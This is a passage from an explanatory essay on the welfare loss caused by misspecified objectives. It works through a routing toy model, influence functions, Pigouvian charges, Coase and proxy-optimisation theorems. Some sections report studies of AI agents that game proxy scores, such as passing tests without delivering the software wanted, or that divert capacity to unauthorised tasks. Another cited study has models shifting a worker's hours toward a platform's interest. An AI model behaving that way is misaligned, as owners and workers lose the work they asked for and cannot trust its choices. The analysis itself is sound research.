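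*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) derives a general version of this calculation that allows for constraints. The paper studies systems that predict costs and then choose the plan with the lowest predicted cost. It measures the result by *regret*, the extra true cost of acting on the predicted costs instead of the true ones. Regret corresponds to the welfare gap, and an error in the predicted costs corresponds to a gradient error.

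They found that the shift in the plan can be calculated in two steps. The first divides the prediction error by the curvature, which amplifies errors in flat directions. The second discards any part of the result that would break a binding constraint. Lee and colleagues used this to train predictors to correct only the errors that affect decisions. In the town, fixing the total at eight hundred cars an hour makes it harmless to forget both groups of residents, because that error only raised the total. The constraint does not protect against the error in the last row, which moves cars between the streets without changing the total.

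### Systematic error and noise

A designer who estimates the residents' harm from data makes a random error as well as any systematic one. Because the loss is quadratic, the random errors do not cancel. A survey that is equally likely to put the harm 2 units too high or too low is right on average, but the loss is 1 in either case.

Averaging n independent surveys reduces the average gap to 1/n. The company could instead borrow another town's noise model, which always understates the harm by 1 unit and so produces a gap of 0.25 every time. This is smaller than the average gap with three or fewer surveys, equal to it with four, and larger with five or more.

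*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for large samples. It compares three ways of making a decision from data. The first optimises directly on the observations. The second fits a statistical model and then optimises as if the model were true. The third chooses the model's parameters so that the resulting decision does well on the observations. When the model is badly wrong relative to the noise in the data, the first method does best and the second worst. When the model is only slightly wrong, the order reverses. When the model's error and the noise are about equal, the first method has the least bias and the second the least variance, and the best choice depends on the case.

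Lan and colleagues also found that some errors in a model have almost no effect on the decision, including errors that its fitted parameters can compensate for. An analyst therefore can't use a model's overall fit to the data to judge how much harm it does, for much the same reason that the company can't calculate its loss from its error in the total benefit.

### The influence function in *POTs*

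Kulynych and colleagues instead started with a faulty formula and asked how quickly the true benefit rises as someone begins to correct it. They adapted a method that Koh and Liang (2017) had used in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* to trace a machine-learning model's predictions back to its training data.

Koh and Liang wanted to know how a model would change if it were trained without a particular example. Retraining it once for every example would take too long, so they used the slope and curvature of the training objective to calculate how fast the model's parameters would change if one example's weight in the objective changed by a tiny amount, ε. Statisticians call this rate of change an *influence function*. They also calculated the effect of moving a weight of ε from an example to an altered copy of it.

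Kulynych and colleagues moved the weight from the specified benefit to the true one. The partly corrected benefit is

(1 − ε) B̂(θ) + ε B(θ).

The provider uses its own formula at ε = 0 and the right one at ε = 1. Let θ*(ε) be the setting a generous provider chooses for a given ε. The influence function of the gap is the rate at which B(θ*(ε)) changes as ε increases from zero.

Besides strict concavity and a slope of B̂ close to zero at θ*, their derivation requires all three functions to have second derivatives. It starts from a theorem by Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker. At a Pareto-optimal setting, the slopes of the two objectives must pull in opposite directions, since otherwise a small step would improve both. In symbols, there is a number λ between 0 and 1 for which

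λ∇U(θ*) + (1 − λ)∇B̂(θ*) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each parameter. The number λ is the weight on the provider's own utility in the compromise. For the generous routing company it is zero. At five hundred cars an hour the slope of B̂ is zero but advertising revenue is still rising, so the equation holds only if revenue has no weight.

The same condition must hold at the new setting after the correction, with the partly corrected benefit in place of B̂. Kulynych and colleagues rewrote it in terms of the old setting by treating each slope as a straight line near θ*. This linearisation gives the change in the setting:

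Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇[B(θ*) − B̂(θ*)] ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇B(θ*).

Here H is the Hessian of the provider's combined objective, λU + (1 − λ)B̂. The second step drops the slope of B̂ because it is close to zero. Multiplying the change in the setting by the slope of B, and dividing by ε, gives the influence function:

influence function ≈ −∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇B(θ*).

H is negative at a peak, so the result is positive, and a small correction raises the true benefit, unless the slope of B is zero. Kulynych and colleagues showed that the rate is at least a constant times the squared length of ∇B(θ*). For the generous company, the slope of B at θ* is the gradient error with its sign reversed, so this lower bound is also quadratic in the error.

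### Checking the influence function on the town

Kulynych and colleagues gave no numerical example in their derivation, and the arithmetic that follows is not theirs. In the town with one street, the partly corrected benefit is (10 − 2ε)θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 5 − ε. Putting this setting into the true benefit gives

B(5 − ε) = 8(5 − ε) − (5 − ε)² = 15 + 2ε − ε².

At ε = 0, this rises at a rate of 2 per unit of ε. The influence function gives the same rate, (−2)²/2 = 2, because the slope of B at five hundred cars an hour is −2 and H is −2.

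| Weight on the true benefit (ε) | Cars an hour | True benefit | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 475 | 15.4375 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 15.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 425 | 15.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 400 | 16 | 0 |

The initial rate is 2, so multiplying it by a full correction, ε = 1, predicts a gain of 2 units. The whole gap is only 1, because the rate falls steadily to zero as the setting approaches the peak, making its average half its initial value. The gap is therefore half the influence function here, as it is whenever B and B̂ have the same constant curvature and the provider is generous. With the faulty congestion formula, 8θ − 0.8θ², the influence function is 2.5 but the gap is still 1.

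The gap between the initial rate and the total effect mattered less to Koh and Liang because removing one of n training examples changes its weight by only 1/n. In one test, they trained a model on 55,000 images to recognise handwritten digits. The influence function closely predicted how much the model's error changed when they removed an image and retrained. Replacing a whole benefit formula is a much larger change than removing one image.

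The influence function also doesn't match Kulynych and colleagues' verbal descriptions of it. The externality shrinks as more weight goes to the corrected benefit, as the last column of the table shows, but they wrote that the influence function models how fast it "grows". In their main text, they described the result as the sensitivity of ΔB to an infinitesimal error in B̂. Measuring that would require starting from the correct formula and adding a little of the error. If the company leaves out a fraction δ of the residents' harm, the gap is δ², which grows at a rate of zero when δ is 0. The influence function is the rate when δ is 1, where the company leaves out all of the harm.

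Their conclusion that the loss is approximately quadratic in a small error is still right, because it follows from the direct calculation with slopes and curvature. Their lower bound shows only that the rate is at least proportional to the squared slope. Showing that it is also at most proportional to the squared slope requires a minimum size for the curvature.

Kulynych and colleagues also dropped a factor of 1 − λ when they solved for Δθ. It should multiply the right-hand side because only that share of the provider's objective changes. The omission makes no difference for the generous company, where λ = 0 and the factor is 1.

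The published expression overstates the gain for the self-interested company, which gives equal weight to its revenue and its specified benefit (λ = ½). With the residents missing from its formula, the company sends 550 cars an hour. As it starts to correct the formula, the true benefit rises at a rate of 1.5, but the published expression gives 4.5. Omitting the factor doubles the rate, and the rest of the discrepancy comes from treating the slope of B̂ as zero, when for this company it is −1. The assumption of near-optimality excludes this case, so the published result is safe to use where its assumptions hold, but not for a provider that trades social benefit for profit.

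### When the formula holds

The second-order formula applies only when the ideal and chosen settings are inside the permitted range, where the slopes are zero. Suppose each hundred cars an hour did the residents 12 units of harm instead of 2. The true benefit would be −2θ − θ², and the best setting would be no cars at all. The slope there is −2, so the company would reduce traffic further if it could. If it understated the harm by less than 2 units, it would still send no cars and lose nothing. If it understated the harm by 4, it would send a hundred cars an hour and lose 3 units, whereas the formula would give a move of two hundred and a loss of 4. Lee and colleagues handle limits like this by assuming that the error is too small to change which constraints bind.

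The functions must also be smooth, with a single peak that is not too flat. If traffic cannot be divided between two streets, the choice between them has no slope. If a benefit function has two peaks of nearly equal height, a tiny error can move the system from one to the other.

Strict concavity rules out a second peak but still allows the curvature to be zero at the maximum. For example, 16 − (θ − 4)⁴ has zero curvature at its maximum, θ = 4, so the formula divides by zero. A gradient error of 2 causes a loss of about 0.4 units. Making the error a thousand times smaller reduces the loss by a factor of ten thousand, whereas the quadratic rule would give a factor of a million.

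The formula is accurate when the error is small enough that the curvature hardly changes between θ° and θ*. Suppose the true benefit were 8 ln θ − 2θ, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its peak is also at four hundred cars an hour, but its curvature weakens as traffic increases. A gradient error of 0.1 produces a gap of 0.0107, compared with 0.01 from the formula. An error of 0.2 produces a gap of 0.046, compared with 0.04. The underestimate worsens as the error grows, and for large errors the formula can fail completely.

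Finally, the system must not already deviate from the ideal for another reason, such as self-interest. If it does, even a small error has a first-order effect on the loss.

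## Comparing the loss with Pigou's divergence of private and social costs

Kulynych and colleagues drew a parallel between ΔB and Pigou's divergence of social and private costs, but it is inexact. Pigou compared slopes, whereas ΔB is a difference between two levels of benefit. His divergence therefore corresponds to the gradient error, and the welfare gap corresponds to the loss that the divergence causes.

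### What Pigou compared

In Part II, chapter IX of *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou explained that marginal private and marginal social net products diverge because some of what an investment produces, good or bad, initially goes to people other than the investor.

One of Pigou's cases is a tenant farmer whose lease is running out. Much of the benefit from improving the land would come after the farmer has left, so the farmer invests too little. He noted that tenants near the end of a lease often take so much out of the soil that yields fall for some years. The farmer and landlord can deal with this in the lease, for example by agreeing on compensation for improvements.

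People who live near a smoking factory have no such contract with its owner. Pigou cited a 1918 study that compared the weekly washing of working-class households in smoky Manchester and clean Harrogate. Each Manchester household spent 7½ old pence more a week on fuel and washing materials, or over £290,000 a year for the whole city.

Pigou did not treat every loss to other people as a divergence. When a firm with better machinery drives down the price of a product, its competitors lose money but their customers gain as much. He therefore saw no reason to make railways compensate canals. A designer has to count both the savings and the loss or neither, because a formula that counted only the customers' savings would overstate the benefit.

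### From a difference in slopes to a loss

If the drivers are the private party, the slope of their gain is the marginal private net product of sending cars through the town, and the slope of the true benefit is the marginal social net product. The gradient error of 2 is the divergence between them.

On a graph, the drivers' marginal gain falls from 2 to 0 between four hundred and five hundred cars an hour, while the residents' marginal harm stays at 2. The region between the two lines is a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 2, and its area is the welfare gap. Economists call this gap a *deadweight loss*, because nobody receives what is lost, and they call the triangle a Harberger triangle, after Arnold Harberger. The quadratic formula for small errors also gives this area.

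| Quantity at 500 cars an hour | Economists' term | Term for a misspecified system | Size in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two slopes | Marginal external cost | Gradient error | 2 per hundred cars |
| Residents' whole loss | Total external cost | Difference between specified and true benefit | 10 |
| Loss compared with the best setting | Deadweight loss | Welfare gap | 1 |

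Pigou's divergence can exist without a gap, for example when the road can carry only three hundred cars an hour. The system then causes no externality by Kulynych and colleagues' definition, although the residents lose 6 units.

A gap can also exist without a divergence, when a company stops at the lower of two peaks and both slopes are zero there.

### A charge for the missing cost

Pigou proposed that the State could remove a divergence with taxes or subsidies. One of his examples was the British duty on petrol and licence tax on cars, which paid for roads.

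In the town, a charge of 2 units for every hundred cars reduces the drivers' gain to 10θ − θ² − 2θ. This has the same slope as the true benefit, so the company sends four hundred cars an hour. Compared with before the charge, the drivers are 9 units worse off, the residents are 2 better off and the treasury is 8 better off. The net gain is 1, which closes the gap.

The charge works only because the company left the treasury out of "society" along with the residents. If the company counted the treasury's 8 units as a public benefit, they would cancel the drivers' payments, and it would continue to send five hundred cars. A charge is therefore better suited to investors who look after their own interests than to a designer who is trying to count everyone.

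The regulator must also set the right charge, which is the marginal harm at the ideal setting. This may differ from the marginal harm at the current setting. Suppose the residents lose θ²/4 units instead of 2θ. The ideal is again 400 cars an hour, where the marginal harm is 2, but at the current 500 it is 2.5. A regulator who charges 2.5 will cut traffic too far, to 375 cars an hour.

Repeatedly measuring the harm and resetting the charge would bring traffic to 406 cars, then 398, and eventually 400. The corrections shrink because the residents' marginal harm rises more slowly than the drivers' marginal gain falls. If the harm rose faster than the gain fell, the corrections would grow each time.

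A regulator's error can do as much damage as a designer's. In the original town, a charge of 4 units would cut traffic to three hundred cars an hour and leave a gap of 1, the same gap as with no charge.

Pigou thought that some activities should be prohibited rather than taxed. His examples were hard bargaining that squeezes customers or workers, and fraud, where even the first unit of effort can make society worse off. A tax that raises revenue can't fully remedy such a case, because it raises revenue only if the activity continues. If every hundred cars did 12 units of harm, the best level of traffic would be zero. A charge of 8 would leave a hundred cars an hour on the road and raise 8 units, but society would still be 3 units worse off than with no traffic. A charge of 10 or more would stop the traffic and raise nothing.

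### Two roads

A standard example associated with Pigou shows how much self-interested drivers can lose without any company directing them. Many drivers travel between the same two places and can take a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so every driver takes it, and each trip takes an hour. If only half the drivers took it, their trips would take 30 minutes and the other half's an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. This is the minimum, because when a fraction x of drivers takes the narrow road, the average time is x² + 1 − x hours, which is lowest at x = ½. The drivers therefore lose 15 minutes on average, and their travel time is 4/3 of the minimum.

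Kulynych and colleagues wrote that heavy use of apps such as Waze can worsen congestion for all drivers, and this example comes close to that. Suppose only half of the drivers know about the narrow road at first. An app then shows it to everyone and always recommends the faster route. The drivers who used to take the wide road save no time, and those who already took the narrow one lose half an hour.

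A well-meaning planner would produce the same outcome by minimising the wrong total,

x²/2 + 1 − x.

The misspecified objective has slope x − 1, so it is lowest when everyone takes the narrow road. Its x²/2 term is the total time drivers would spend on the narrow road if they joined one after another and each was delayed only by those already there. The term omits the delay that each newcomer causes to those earlier drivers, which makes up the other half of x². Drivers who correctly judge their own interests therefore all take the narrow road, just as they would if a single optimiser assigned them to roads by minimising this objective.

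A toll on the narrow road equivalent to half an hour of travel time corrects this. When half of the drivers use that road, one more driver adds half an hour to the others' combined travel time, and the toll charges each driver for that delay. Drivers then compare x + ½ with 1, and half of them choose each road. Each driver now either spends an hour on the wide road or spends half an hour on the narrow one and pays the toll, so no driver is better off than before. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll, and the drivers benefit only if the collector spends the money on them.

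In computer science, the *price of anarchy* is the ratio of the cost of self-interested choices to the lowest possible cost. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that it is at most 4/3 in any road network where each road's delay is a linear function of its traffic. A network of two roads can reach this maximum.

A short proof starts with a road that takes af + b hours when it carries traffic f, where a and b are not negative. Let f be the traffic on each road when drivers choose for themselves, and let y be the traffic under any other plan. If delays stayed as they are under f, switching to the plan y could not save time, because every driver already uses a fastest route. Adding over all roads,

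Σ f(af + b) ≤ Σ y(af + b) = Σ y(ay + b) + Σ ay(f − y).

The left-hand side is the total time under self-interested choice, and the first sum on the far right is the total time under y. Since y(f − y) is at most f²/4, the last sum is at most a quarter of the left-hand side. The total time under y is therefore at least three quarters of the self-interested total, even if y is the best possible plan.

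The bound requires linear delays. If the narrow road took x⁴ hours, everyone would still use it and spend an hour, but the best average would be about 28 minutes. The ratio would then be about 2.15.

The bound also depends on the fact that, with linear delays, the delay a driver causes to others is never more than the driver's own travel time. The harm to the town's residents has no such limit. If every hundred cars did them 6 units of harm, the company would still send five hundred cars an hour and the true benefit would be −5, whereas two hundred cars would give a benefit of 4.

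### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

The drivers on the narrow road pursue their own interests correctly, whereas the idealised designer is mistaken about everyone's interests. The loss can be calculated the same way in both cases, but Pigou thought the two problems called for different responses.

Medema (2006), in *Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"*, examined a lecture published in 1935 in which Pigou distinguished the waste people cause by pursuing their own ends badly from the waste that arises when private and social interests diverge. A manufacturer who misjudges demand and makes goods that too few people want causes the first kind. The second kind can occur without a mistake, as when a factory owner lets smoke drift over the town.

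Central planning would prevent the manufacturer's mistakes only if officials could forecast demand better than businesses do, which Pigou doubted. He was more hopeful that officials could correct divergences. As Medema explains, officials may be able to see a divergence as it happens, and the people causing it are unlikely to stop on their own because stopping is against their interests.

The mistaken designer resembles both the factory owner and the manufacturer. When the routing company leaves residents out of its formula, an official can see the congested streets, just as an official can see the factory's smoke. Unlike the factory owner, though, the company would change its formula once someone told it about the harm. A designer that misjudges what its own users want is more like the manufacturer, and a regulator may judge those wants no better.

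Error and self-interest can also occur together. Pigou thought that "mere ignorance and inertia" kept many factories from installing smoke-preventing equipment that would have paid for itself in saved fuel. He added that the general interest required more of this equipment than was profitable. Information about the fuel savings would address the ignorance, but getting owners to install the rest would take a charge or a rule.

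Someone still has to know the true benefit, at least at the margin, to inform the designer or set the charge. Pigou did not assume that governments would know it, or even that they would try to maximise it. According to Medema, he regarded a divergence as only a "prima facie case" for State action, which also depended on whether the particular government could choose the right measure and carry it out. Pigou expected lobbying to direct the State's help towards the strong instead of the weak, who needed it more, and hoped that appointed commissions would resist this pressure better than politicians. He also warned against comparing private enterprise with "the best adjustment that economists in their studies can imagine", decades before Demsetz criticised the nirvana approach.

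### Coase's objection

Ronald Coase challenged the case for corrective charges in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that the cars harm the residents, but stopping the cars would harm the drivers, so the question is which arrangement has the greatest total value. If people have clear legal rights and can bargain without cost, they will reach that arrangement themselves.

In the town, removing the last hundred cars is worth 2 units to the residents and costs the drivers 1, so both sides gain if the residents pay something in between. If the residents instead have a legal right to quiet streets, the drivers will pay for permission to use them, but only up to four hundred cars an hour, because beyond that another car is worth less to the drivers than the harm it does. The legal right affects who pays, but traffic is four hundred cars an hour in both cases.

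Coase also stressed that the victims may be able to avoid the harm more cheaply. Suppose the residents could keep out all the noise and fumes by fitting better windows at a total cost of 3 units. With the new windows and five hundred cars an hour, the net benefit would be 25 − 3 = 22, compared with at most 16 without the windows. Residents facing a loss of 10 units would buy the windows anyway, so the company's formula would produce the best setting even though it ignores the residents. A charge of 2 units per hundred cars would reduce the net benefit to 21. If the residents also received full compensation for the noise, they would have no reason to buy windows, and the net benefit would be 16.

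An analyst calculating a welfare gap therefore has to consider what both the affected people and the designer can do. With the windows, the same omission from the formula causes no loss.

The usual reply to Coase is that bargaining works when the parties are few, but a town has thousands of residents, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Pigou had already allowed for an exception of Coase's kind. He counted the damage done by rabbits from a neighbour's game preserve as a divergence, unless the two occupiers were landlord and tenant, who could settle it through the rent.

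William Baumol defended the charge in *On Taxation and the Control of Externalities* (1972). He argued that when there are many victims, a charge equal to the marginal harm gives the right result if the victims receive no compensation, because they then still have a reason to protect themselves. In the window example, the right charge is zero because no harm remains once the residents have fitted the windows. Baumol's reply preserves the principle, but to apply it the regulator must know how the victims could protect themselves and at what cost.

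Using both a charge and a bargain can also overcorrect. With the charge of 2 already in place, the residents could still pay the drivers to remove more cars. Traffic would then fall to three hundred an hour, and the gap would again be 1.

Coase's argument applies differently to a designer who is merely mistaken. If the residents offered the routing company money to send fewer cars, the company would learn from the offer that the traffic was harming them. Because it wants to benefit society, it could correct its formula and decline the payment. The residents would need a way to reach the company, but they wouldn't need enough money to change its mind.

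### When software chooses for a worker

A mistaken system can also harm the person it serves, and a tax can then work like Pigou's charge. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) considers workers who let an AI agent choose their hours. The government sees the workers' earnings but not how the agent chose their hours.

Zhang and colleagues distinguished the total welfare lost through the agent's choice from what they called the *marginal execution wedge*. The wedge is the slope of the worker's true well-being at the income that the agent has chosen:

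ξ = u′(c)(1 − T′) − v′(ℓ)/w.

Here u′(c) is the value to the worker of a little more spending, T′ is the marginal tax rate, v′(ℓ) is the burden of a little more work, and w is what an hour of work produces. If ξ is negative, the agent has made the worker work too much. ξ would be zero if the worker had chosen freely and correctly.

Suppose Ana and Ben earn the same hourly wage. Ana's well-being from working h tens of hours a week is 8h − h², which is highest at 40 hours. Ben's is 12h − h², which is highest at 60. The agent has both of them work 50 hours. They have the same income, and each loses 1 unit of well-being, but the wedge is −2 for Ana and 2 for Ben. A tax change that slightly reduced their hours would help Ana and hurt Ben. A government can't tell from the size of the welfare loss whether to raise or lower hours, so it also needs to know the slope.

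Zhang and colleagues added the wedge to the standard formula for the best marginal tax rate, which they rearranged as

T′ = (A − Bχ)/(A + B).

A is the social gain from taking a little more money from everyone above a given income, and B is how strongly earnings at that income respond to the tax. χ is the average wedge, converted into units of public money and weighted towards workers who respond more strongly to the tax. If A and B are equal and the agents make no error, the rate is 50 per cent. If A and B are unchanged but χ is −0.2 because the agents cause overwork, the rate is 60 per cent. When there is no gain from redistribution, A is zero and the rate is −χ, which is Pigou's charge, equal to the marginal harm.

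The harm here falls on the worker, not on a third party. Zhang and colleagues noted that an agent can create a wedge without serving a platform's interests, since even a benevolent assistant creates one if it misunderstands the worker's preferences. They added that correcting the agent's objective, or letting workers override it, would address the problem more directly than a tax.

Their laboratory experiment suggests that the sign of the wedge would be hard to guess. In 4,500 runs, models from five families chose weekly working hours from a list that showed each option's welfare score. When told to serve the worker, the models chose the highest-scoring option in essentially all runs. When the instructions added a platform's interest in completed work, Claude mostly kept to the highest score, GLM mostly chose fewer hours, GPT-mini mostly chose more, and Qwen moved substantially in both directions.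 The same instructions can therefore lead one model to recommend too much work and another too little, although the task was artificial and the results do not measure any real worker's wedge.

### Prices and investment in AI capacity

A charge on one company assumes that the rest of the economy stays the same. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, built a model in which wages, prices and risks also respond. Each firm installs computing capacity and hands it to an AI agent. The agent uses an amount a for productive work and diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task that earns it a "proxy score", such as passing performance tests without delivering the software that the owner wanted. It maximises

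mΠ(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Π(a) is the firm's profit, and m is the share of profit that the agent expects to survive a possible economy-wide loss. The weight on the proxy score is ψ, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops being worthwhile. The owner does not value the second term at all, so for the owner it is an error in the objective.

Market prices partly restrain the agents. When agents divert more capacity, firms produce less and need fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining productive capacity more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. But diversion also makes the economy-wide loss more likely. That lowers the value of profit but not of the proxy score, so it encourages more diversion.

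Each owner decides how much capacity to install, taking wages and the risk of the common loss as given. Pinter split the difference between the marginal return to society and the marginal return to owners into three terms.

| Term | Formula | What individual owners leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Price effect | β(k⁰ − μ) | When all firms expand, wages rise, productive work becomes less profitable and agents divert more |
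| Incentive effect | β(k − k⁰) | A higher risk of loss makes profit less attractive to the agents, so they divert more |
| Direct risk effect | βq′(X)x log ρ | More diversion makes it more likely that people will lose part of their income |

In these formulas, β is the weight on the future, and μ is the extra dividend that an owner expects from one more unit of capacity, as a share of output. When all firms expand, the proportional rise in output is k⁰ if the risk stays fixed and k if the risk responds. X is total diversion, x is how much it rises with capacity, q′(X) is how fast the probability of loss rises with diversion, and ρ is the share of income left after a loss.

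With one sector, all three terms are negative as long as agents divert something and the feedback through risk is not too strong. Private investors then install too much capacity.

The price effect is consistent with Pigou's argument about railways and canals. Higher wages by themselves only move income from owners to workers, but in this model they cause a loss because the agents respond by diverting more. If owners hire their workers before the agents allocate capacity, the price effect disappears, but the two effects of risk remain.

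In Pinter's numerical illustration, private investors stop at a capacity of 1, where their marginal benefit equals the marginal cost of 0.200. Society's marginal benefit there is only about 0.141, and the best capacity for society is about 0.860. Approximating the marginal benefit and cost curves as straight lines gives a Harberger triangle of ½ × 0.059 × 0.140, or about 0.004, a figure Pinter does not report. This loss is about as large as the welfare gain in the model from a 0.4 per cent rise in consumption at the time of the investment. A difference of nearly 30 per cent between the private and social marginal returns produces quite a small loss.

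A marginal calculation like this can leave out larger losses. With different parameters, Pinter found three equilibria for the same installed capacity, in which agents diverted about 3, 35 and 87 per cent of that capacity. A small charge on capacity corrects the slope near one equilibrium but may not move the economy to a better one.

Adding a second sector can reverse the conclusion that firms invest too much. Suppose one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers want the two together. More AI capacity in the device sector increases the supply of devices and makes software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so agents in software firms have more reason to do productive work. In Pinter's example, software agents divert about 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 per cent. One more unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by about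 0.021 units, and firms install too little device capacity.

A small charge on software capacity therefore raises welfare in the example, while one on device capacity lowers it, even though agents in both sectors divert capacity. An equal charge on both raises welfare because the gain from the software sector outweighs the loss from the device sector. Pinter repeated the calculation with 27 combinations of weights on the proxy scores. Expanding the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14, so total diversion alone doesn't reliably show which sector to charge. The reversal also requires that the two goods not be too easily substituted for each other. With the labour share in Pinter's example, diversion can no longer fall in this way once the elasticity of substitution reaches 3.5.

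Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so Pinter asked language models for plausible values. The responses were labelled as coming from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, and each gave three assessments of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Their central estimates implied that agents would divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity and that the annual probability of a common loss would be 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. Each set of central estimates gave a single equilibrium, and the common risk added little to the diversion.

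These numbers are weak evidence. Pinter acknowledged that the low diversion was largely an input, since the models had supplied the level of diversion without common risk. Pinter also could not verify the exact model versions or settings. The models' more pessimistic answers differed greatly from their central ones, and two of the 36 scenarios they proposed implied loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent. The twelve answers came from four model families, so they are not twelve independent observations, and the models are the kind of system whose behaviour is in question.

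## Bounding the loss when the error is large

Where the small-error formula fails, an analyst can still bound the welfare gap from above by finding the largest possible difference between the specified and true benefits.

### A bound from the largest error

Suppose B̂ differs from B by no more than η at every permitted setting. The welfare gap is then at most 2η. The proof takes three lines:

B(θ°) ≤ B̂(θ°) + η, because the formula understates the ideal setting by η at most

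B̂(θ°) ≤ B̂(θ*), because no setting has a higher specified benefit than the chosen one

B̂(θ*) ≤ B(θ*) + η, because the formula overstates the chosen setting by η at most

Together these give B(θ°) ≤ B(θ*) + 2η.

The proof uses no slopes or curvatures, so the bound also holds for functions with several peaks and for choices between discrete options. Suppose all the traffic must take either Ash Street, where the true benefit is 12, or Birch Street, where it is 10. If the company's formula gives 10.9 for Ash and 11 for Birch, the company picks Birch and society loses 2 units. The largest error is 1.1, so the bound is 2.2, just above the actual loss.

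The bound is much looser in the town with one street. If the company can send up to eight hundred cars an hour, leaving out the residents' loss of 2θ creates an error of up to 16 and a bound of 32, although the gap is only 1. Subtracting 8 from the formula at every setting would not change the company's choice, but it would cut the largest error to 8 and the bound to 16. A sharper version of the argument needs only the errors at the chosen and ideal settings. Writing e(θ) for B̂(θ) − B(θ), as before,

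welfare gap ≤ e(θ*) − e(θ°) = 10 − 8 = 2.

This is just twice the real gap, but an analyst has to know the ideal setting to calculate it.

Rescaling can make the bound useless. If the company multiplied the correct formula by 100, society would still lose nothing, but the error at four hundred cars an hour would be 1,584 and the bound would be 3,168. Before using the bound, an analyst should find the constant and positive multiplier that bring B̂ closest to B.

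The error must be at most η at every permitted setting, including ones that nobody expects the system to use, because an optimiser compares all the settings and one large overestimate can decide the result. Suppose the company scores 1,000 routing plans. It scores 999 correctly, and the best of these is worth 16. The last plan sends lorries past a hospital and has a true benefit of −50, but the formula gives it 17. The average error is only 0.067, yet the company picks this plan and society loses 66 units.

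Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that a fixed limit on the error is often unrealistic, because in many of the cases they considered the proxy could be arbitrarily far from the true reward in some situations. One was a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while everyone drives normally, but a designer who has only seen normal driving can't tell how well speed tracks commuting time when the self-driving cars behave differently.

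An error that is small relative to the largest reward can also eliminate all the available benefit, as an example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows.

Suppose a system collects a large reward, M, at its final goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state, so that it can reach the goal only once in a hundred steps, for an average reward of about M/100 a step. The proxy is correct except that it also awards M/20 for each step spent at a stage that is useful only for reaching the goal. Staying at that stage scores higher on the proxy than reaching the goal does, so the system stays there and earns no true reward. It loses about M/100 a step, which is within the bound of M/10, but the bound is about ten times the most the system could lose.

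### Leaving out what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies designers who omit some of the things that matter from the utility function. In the model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, such as fast journeys, quiet streets and clean air, and more of any attribute is better. The attributes share a limited resource, so past some point people can have more of one only by accepting less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

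The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The robot starts from the present state and moves through feasible states, increasing the proxy towards its maximum, or indefinitely if it has no maximum.

Their Theorem 1 states that if the robot settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a mentioned attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have settled.

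Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the model with a system that ranks content for users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true benefit is the sum of these four values. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. The true benefit is therefore highest when each value is 5, for a total of 20. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two.

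The table shows one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero. At first, the ranking is diverse and good for the community but earns little.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the ranking had neglected revenue and engagement. The true benefit then falls, fastest at the end, where raising the proxy by its last 0.14 units lowers the true benefit by almost 1.9 units. The final welfare gap is 5.9. It would be 10 if the proxy included one attribute and 2.7 if it included three.

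### When the loss has no limit

Reaching a floor need not be disastrous, since the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which reaching it is disastrous if the floor is low enough. The condition is that, for every level of true benefit, however bad, the set of states that are at least that good and that the resource limit allows, ignoring the floors, is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction must therefore lead to a state that the resource limit rules out or that is worse than the chosen level.

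If the condition holds, optimising any continuous proxy of this kind that omits an attribute eventually brings the true benefit to or below the chosen level, provided the floor on an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is a proxy and an optimisation path along which the true benefit keeps returning to a fixed level, however low the floors are.

An example with two attributes shows the difference. Let x be the speed of drivers' journeys and y the quiet of the residents' street, both measured from an ordinary day, with x + y at most 0. Suppose the true benefit is

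B = −exp(−x) − exp(−y),

where exp(−x) is e to the power −x. Each attribute matters little when there is plenty of it and a great deal when it is scarce. The ideal is x = y = 0, where B is −2. If the proxy is x alone, the optimiser lowers y to its floor, b, and raises x to −b.

| Floor on quiet (b) | Chosen x and y | True benefit | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, −1 | −3.1 | 1.1 |
| −5 | 5, −5 | −148 | 146 |
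| −10 | 10, −10 | −22,026 | 22,024 |

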